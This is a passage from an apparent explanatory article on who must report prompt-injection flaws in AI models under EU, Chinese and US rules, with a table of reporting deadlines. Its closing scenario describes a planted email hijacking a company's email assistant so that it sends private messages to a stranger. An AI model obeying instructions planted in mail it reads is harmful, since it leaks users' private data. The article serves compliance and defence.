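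Stewards do not yet have to report, because the article that sets out their duties applies only from December 2027. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists them alongside manufacturers, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes them as future users of the platform "once applicable".

Many open-weight developers may not qualify as stewards. The act's definition of open-source software requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Weights alone may not meet that definition. If weights count as software, a developer that publishes them to attract customers to its paid service could instead be a manufacturer, with the full set of duties.

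### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates model developers more directly. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the developer of a new general-purpose model to give integrators documentation of its capabilities and limitations. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027. The documentation must include the model's architecture, licence, input formats, training data and the technical means to integrate it. The minimum contents do not include test results for prompt injection, although a developer could reasonably report them as a limitation.

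Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty to provide documentation to integrators if the weights, architecture and usage information are public and the licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption therefore covers many of the developers who are least likely to know who integrates their models. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

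The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, and its main training covered 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Later Chinese models may exceed it, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

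A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hijacked agent that disabled a hospital's equipment and injured a patient would clearly qualify. A leaked mailbox might also qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right, but it's unclear from the definition how serious the leak must be.

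Integrators have a separate duty to report serious incidents only if their own system is "high-risk", a category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary email assistant would not normally qualify. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so affected integrators should check the current starting date.

An integrator can also become a model provider under the AI Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest treating a company as a provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2, which implies that Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as the original. That is well above the threshold, although Cursor's duties as a provider would cover only its modification.

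### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. They cover companies that provide hardware or software in China, as well as people who find or publish vulnerabilities. A provider that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report includes the product's name, the affected versions, and the flaw's technical features, likely harm and reach. The rules also call for the responsible government departments to share vulnerability information in real time.

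The provider must repair the flaw promptly. If users have to install an update, the provider must tell those affected, including manufacturers further down the supply chain. If the flaw is in a component from another company, the provider must notify that company immediately. On paper, these duties give integrators a clearer right to a warning than the EU's rules on general-purpose models do.

The same rules generally bar people from publishing a vulnerability before the provider has a remedy, unless the provider and the authorities have assessed the need for early publication. People also may not publish tools made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities, or give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. An advisory recommending narrower permissions might count as a remedy. Sending European integrators an early technical warning could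 be risky for a Chinese researcher. It is unclear whether an integrator counts as the "provider" when the flaw is in someone else's weights.

In December 2021 the ministry enforced the reporting system by suspending a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after the company's staff had found a severe flaw in the open-source software component Log4j and had not promptly told the ministry. The ministry also watches agent software, and in February 2026 it warned about poorly configured OpenClaw installations. There appears to be no public case of it applying the two-day rule to a model's weights. The rules cover software products broadly and don't mention models.

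### United States

No federal law generally requires a model developer or an integrator to report a prompt-injection weakness. Federal reporting duties mostly depend on the type of company and the damage done. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and healthcare organisations must report breaches of patient data. Once the government's implementing rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours.

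The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have adapted the national vulnerability databases to AI and created a voluntary database for AI incidents. It lapsed without a vote in the full Senate. Bills to oversee the most advanced models had not become law by early December 2026.

### A hijacked Chinese model in a European product

Suppose a small European company sells the email assistant as a downloadable app. The app depends on a Chinese open-weight model that the company runs on its own servers. On a Monday in December 2026, a customer complains that the assistant has sent private messages to a stranger. The company checks its logs promptly, and at 3 pm on Tuesday it finds the planted email and becomes reasonably certain that an attack occurred.

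The early warning is due by 3 pm on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 3 pm on Friday. If the company treats the case as an exploited vulnerability and on Thursday removes the assistant's permission to write to strangers, its final report is due two weeks after that Thursday. The deadline doesn't depend on new weights, because the permission change is already a mitigating measure.

The company may have to file other reports about the same event. The thresholds and recipients differ, so one report doesn't replace the others.

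| Whom to tell | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The CSIRT in the company's home country, and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | The Cyber Resilience Act covers the product |
| Affected users | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | Same |
| The data protection authority | 72 hours | The leak exposed personal data and probably puts people at risk |
| People whose data leaked | Without undue delay | The risk to them is high |
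| Business customers for whom the company handles personal data | Without undue delay | The leak exposed that data |
| The authority for the EU's NIS2 network-security rules | 24 hours, 72 hours, then about a month | The company is covered, for instance as a medium-sized cloud provider, and the incident is significant |
| The model's developer | No deadline until December 2027 | Voluntary for now, unless a contract requires it |

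If the company handles the mail only on behalf of business customers, those customers normally decide whether to notify the data protection authority and the people affected. A small enterprise cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it can be fined for missing the later ones.

The NIS2 row matters most if the assistant runs only in a browser, because the Cyber Resilience Act would then generally not apply. A medium-sized cloud company could still have to report under NIS2, but a small company with a browser-only product might have to report only under data protection law.

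The company should still tell the developer, because no one else in the table can change the released weights. The developer might pass the technical details to the Chinese ministry within two days. The company can leave out details of its own systems and its customers' mail, as in the two-part report on the GitHub assistant. The Chinese rules don't require the European company to report to the ministry unless it also provides the product in China.

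Other integrators using the same model may not be warned. The CSIRT shares the notification with its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, but this doesn't automatically alert companies whose products contain the same weights. According to Addleshaw Goddard, those companies must report a component's flaw only if someone has exploited it in their own product. The Chinese developer may have to warn manufacturers that use its model, if the two-day rules cover weights and it can identify those manufacturers.
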